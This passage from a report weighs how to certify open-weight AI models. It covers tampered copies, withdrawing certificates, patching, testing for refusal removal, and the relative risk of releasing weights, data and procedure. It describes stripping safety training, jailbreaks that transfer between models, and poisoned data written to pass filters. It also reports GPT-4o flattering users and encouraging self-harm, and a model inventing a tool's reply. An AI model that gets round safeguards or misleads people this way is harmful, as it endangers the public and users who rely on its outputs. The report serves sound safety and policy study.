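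Fine-tuned versions are harder for a certificate to cover because there is no limit to their number, and Fraser and colleagues found that even harmless training examples can weaken refusals. A company that fine-tunes a certified model would need new tests for the result. Certification also cannot depend on filters outside the model, because anyone who runs the model can switch them off. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) nevertheless consider such filters valuable to release with the weights.

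Zingg and colleagues describe attackers who tamper with a model and offer it for download under its original name. Users can detect the tampering by comparing hashes, but not all of them will. Certifying the original model could make the deception more effective, because people may then trust its name more.

A certificate for the exact file would still help a hospital that plans to use the model unaltered, but it would do much less for the public, who are exposed to whatever other people make from the file. To protect the public, the certifier would have to find that even an altered version gives no useful help with, say, making a biological weapon. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers assess the whole range of versions that others could make. It was written by staff at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI,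 the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Ordinary tests show only how badly a model behaves as released. Testers who alter the model get closer to the worst case, though someone else may still find a more effective alteration.

### Withdrawing a certificate

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released the same year, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

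A certifier can withdraw a certificate even when nobody can recall the model, but someone has to tell the users. The certifier could publish the hashes of models that are no longer certified, the website that hosts the model could add a warning, and the developer could write to everyone who registered for the download. All three would miss people who got their copy from a friend or another website, or who run it offline.

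The certifier could reach more of the companies that build on the model by requiring them to register their products and check the list regularly if they want to advertise the certificate. A company would then have a reason to stop using a model that had lost its certificate, but someone misusing the model would not.

### Why repairs help less than in software

Programmers can usually fix a security fault by changing a few lines of code, and users' computers often install the fix automatically. Zingg and colleagues argue that language models lack both advantages. Fine-tuning a model to remove a fault is unreliable and sometimes only makes the fault harder to detect. Retraining from scratch is more dependable but too expensive to repeat for every fault. It also produces a new checkpoint, which needs its own tests.

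There is also no established way to deliver a repair to copies already in use. Users who run a model offline may never hear about it, and the repair may not work on copies that users have fine-tuned.

The most serious difference is that repairing a published model does little to protect people from users who want to misuse it. Suppose a million people have downloaded a model and 90% of them install a repair. This protects 900,000 users if the fault made the model recommend wrong drug doses. But if the fault lets people obtain instructions for a weapon, the repair protects almost nobody, because anyone who wants the instructions will keep the old version. The victims may never have used the model, so they can't protect themselves by updating it.

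Zingg and colleagues conclude that before releasing a model, a developer has to test it on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it. Their argument is strong where misuse could harm many people. But updates still help with faults that mainly endanger the model's own users, as they do in software.

### Separating weights from data and procedure

Most of this added risk comes from publishing the weights. The next table draws on the review by Zingg and colleagues, who treat each component separately.

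| Published component | Possible help to attackers | Evidence of added risk | Possible help to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Removing refusals, finding jailbreaks more efficiently, spreading altered copies | Many experiments | Studying the model's internals, scanning for faults, adding safeguards |
| Data | Finding areas where the model has had little safety training | Mostly indirect | Searching for leaked tests and tracing faults |
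| Procedure | Learning how safeguards and data filters work, in order to evade them | Some experiments | Reviewing the code for malicious parts or a suspicious order of data |

An attacker who has a model's weights can remove its safety training at low cost. Attacks developed on an open model sometimes work on other models, including unrelated ones, so one developer's release can make another developer's closed model less safe.

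The argument about data is weaker. Zingg and colleagues cite experiments showing that models are easier to attack in areas where they have had less training, and infer that an attacker could use published data to find those areas. This is plausible, but an attacker could also find them by trying different prompts. To measure the added risk, researchers would have to give the data to one group of testers and withhold it from another.

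There is some evidence that publishing the procedure helps attackers. They do better when they know a model's guardrails, and if they know how a developer filters its training text, they can write poisoned documents that pass the filter. This second risk mainly affects later models. If a developer publishes its filter after training, the finished model is not exposed to this risk, but the developer should change the filter before using it again.

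Attackers often succeed without any of these materials, using only chat access. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests but 31.5% of those that used human-written jailbreaks. Zingg and colleagues call for research that measures how much risk each component adds, alone and in combination. Until this research is done, a certifier has good grounds for stricter conditions on open weights, but not for penalising a developer that also publishes its data.

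### Arguments for publishing the weights

Defenders of open release reply that outsiders find faults the developer has missed. A month before Apertus 1.5 came out, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried it. The larger model sometimes kept writing after it called another program for information, and made up the program's reply. One company, OnPrem.ai, traced this fault to a wrong setting, which the Apertus team corrected before release. But these testers had early access by invitation, so the episode is stronger evidence for outside testing in general than for publication.

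The research argument for openness is stronger. Even Zingg and colleagues, who think openness currently favours attackers, acknowledge that much of what is known about the weaknesses of language models comes from research on open-weight models, which others then applied to closed ones. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 in 2025 let independent safety researchers study a model close to the best of its time. Such research benefits users of every model, so a certifier who considers only one model's risks would leave this benefit out.

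Defenders can also point to a safeguard that survives publication, which is filtering dangerous knowledge out of the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* found that knowledge removed this way is hard to restore in small models. Zingg and colleagues accept that filtering is one of the few safeguards that remain robust when the weights are public. Casper and colleagues write that it seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for narrower scientific topics. They also cite a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss models in which one form of filtering was ineffective. The reason is unclear because developers rarely publish how much they filtered. A certifier with access to the data and the filter could check this.

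Finally, a downloaded model stays the same. The developer of a hosted model can replace it with a cheaper or less careful version without telling anyone, and tests of the old version would then mislead users. A user with a local copy can compare its hash with the one on the certificate to confirm that it is the model the certifier tested. This is a considerable advantage for a public authority that wants to rely on the same model for years.

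### What open developers do before release

The Apertus project asks people to accept a use policy before they download version 1.5. The download page records their agreement and gives the project a way to send them updates. This makes it easier to announce a repair or a withdrawn certificate, but it can't prevent misuse. The project's Apache 2.0 licence also allows people to pass on copies to others who may never see the page.

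The project therefore also tests what the model could do without its refusals. Xu and colleagues removed the refusal behaviour from versions of each release candidate and gave these versions to outside evaluators. In the project's manual tests, a single risk that was both likely and severe could stop the release. The team does not publish its detailed criteria, because they could help someone cause harm, but it offers the review report on request. Even a project committed to full openness therefore leaves some safety evidence unpublished, and a certifier would have to ask for it.

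Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main protection against malicious use is the model's limited ability, not its training to refuse. That protection weakens as the models improve. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the smaller model's score rose from 51.4% in version 1.0 to 53.5% in version 1.5, and the larger model's rose from 54.9% to 56.7%. These increases are small, and answering such questions is far from building a weapon, but a certificate that relied on a model's limited ability could not carry over to its successor.

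Refusal scores can also mislead certifiers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B complied with 1.6% of the harmful requests in one of the project's tests, compared with 26.5% for the smaller Apertus model. A certifier who looked only at this test would strongly prefer Qwen, but most of that difference could disappear if someone removed the refusals from both models. The risk would then depend on how much each model knows.

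OpenAI also tested for the worst case by deliberately fine-tuning gpt-oss for harmful tasks before releasing it. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests. Tse and colleagues report that selected security partners examined GLM-5.3 first, a wider group then gained access, and the weights became public only after the safety evaluations were complete. A staged release lets the developer stop while it still controls the model.

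There is no standard way yet to run these tests. Studies differ in how they alter a model, what resources they assume an attacker has and how they measure the damage, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that defences can only make this harder. A certificate could therefore state how much effort the safeguards withstood instead of promising that tampering is impossible. For example, it could record that a skilled team with a given budget tried for a month and got no useful help with a certain weapon. It would need to expire soon, because tampering methods improve and computing gets cheaper.

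The budget should reflect the strongest likely attacker, even if most users lack the skill to alter a model. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, which anyone can then download.

They also recommend comparing a new model with what is already available. If equally capable models without safeguards are already in circulation, one more may add little danger, and its developer could reasonably release it. But this is a poor reason to certify the model as safe, because it would be no safer than the others, and the small risks from many such releases can add up to a large one.

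### Publishing the data but not the weights

A developer could also publish its data and procedure while keeping the weights closed. In October 2026, Zingg and colleagues found no notable example of this. Developers probably avoid it because they would take on the commercial and legal risks of disclosure without gaining the users that free weights attract.

Publishing the training data while keeping the weights private would help a certifier. Anyone could search the data for leaked tests, private information or hazardous subjects, and could check the certifier's own searches. The developer could still monitor use, fix faults for every user at once and switch the model off if it lost its certificate. The certifier would have to examine the weights in private and test altered versions of the model, in case someone stole the weights and modified them.

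If the weights were kept closed, outsiders would find it harder to confirm that the published data produced the model they were using. The certifier could check the training record confidentially and publish the hash of the resulting weights. It would then have to make sure that the developer was running those weights. Zingg and colleagues suggest unannounced, periodic checks of closed models for this purpose.

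Anyone who can exactly replay a training run like Open-1B's ends up with the weights, so publishing everything needed for the replay would in effect publish the model to anyone with enough computing power. The developer could give the seed only to the certifier, but a rich company or a government could still use the data and code to train a similar model, without the original developer's monitoring or filters. Few organisations could afford to do this for the largest models, so keeping the weights closed would still keep those models from most people who might misuse them.
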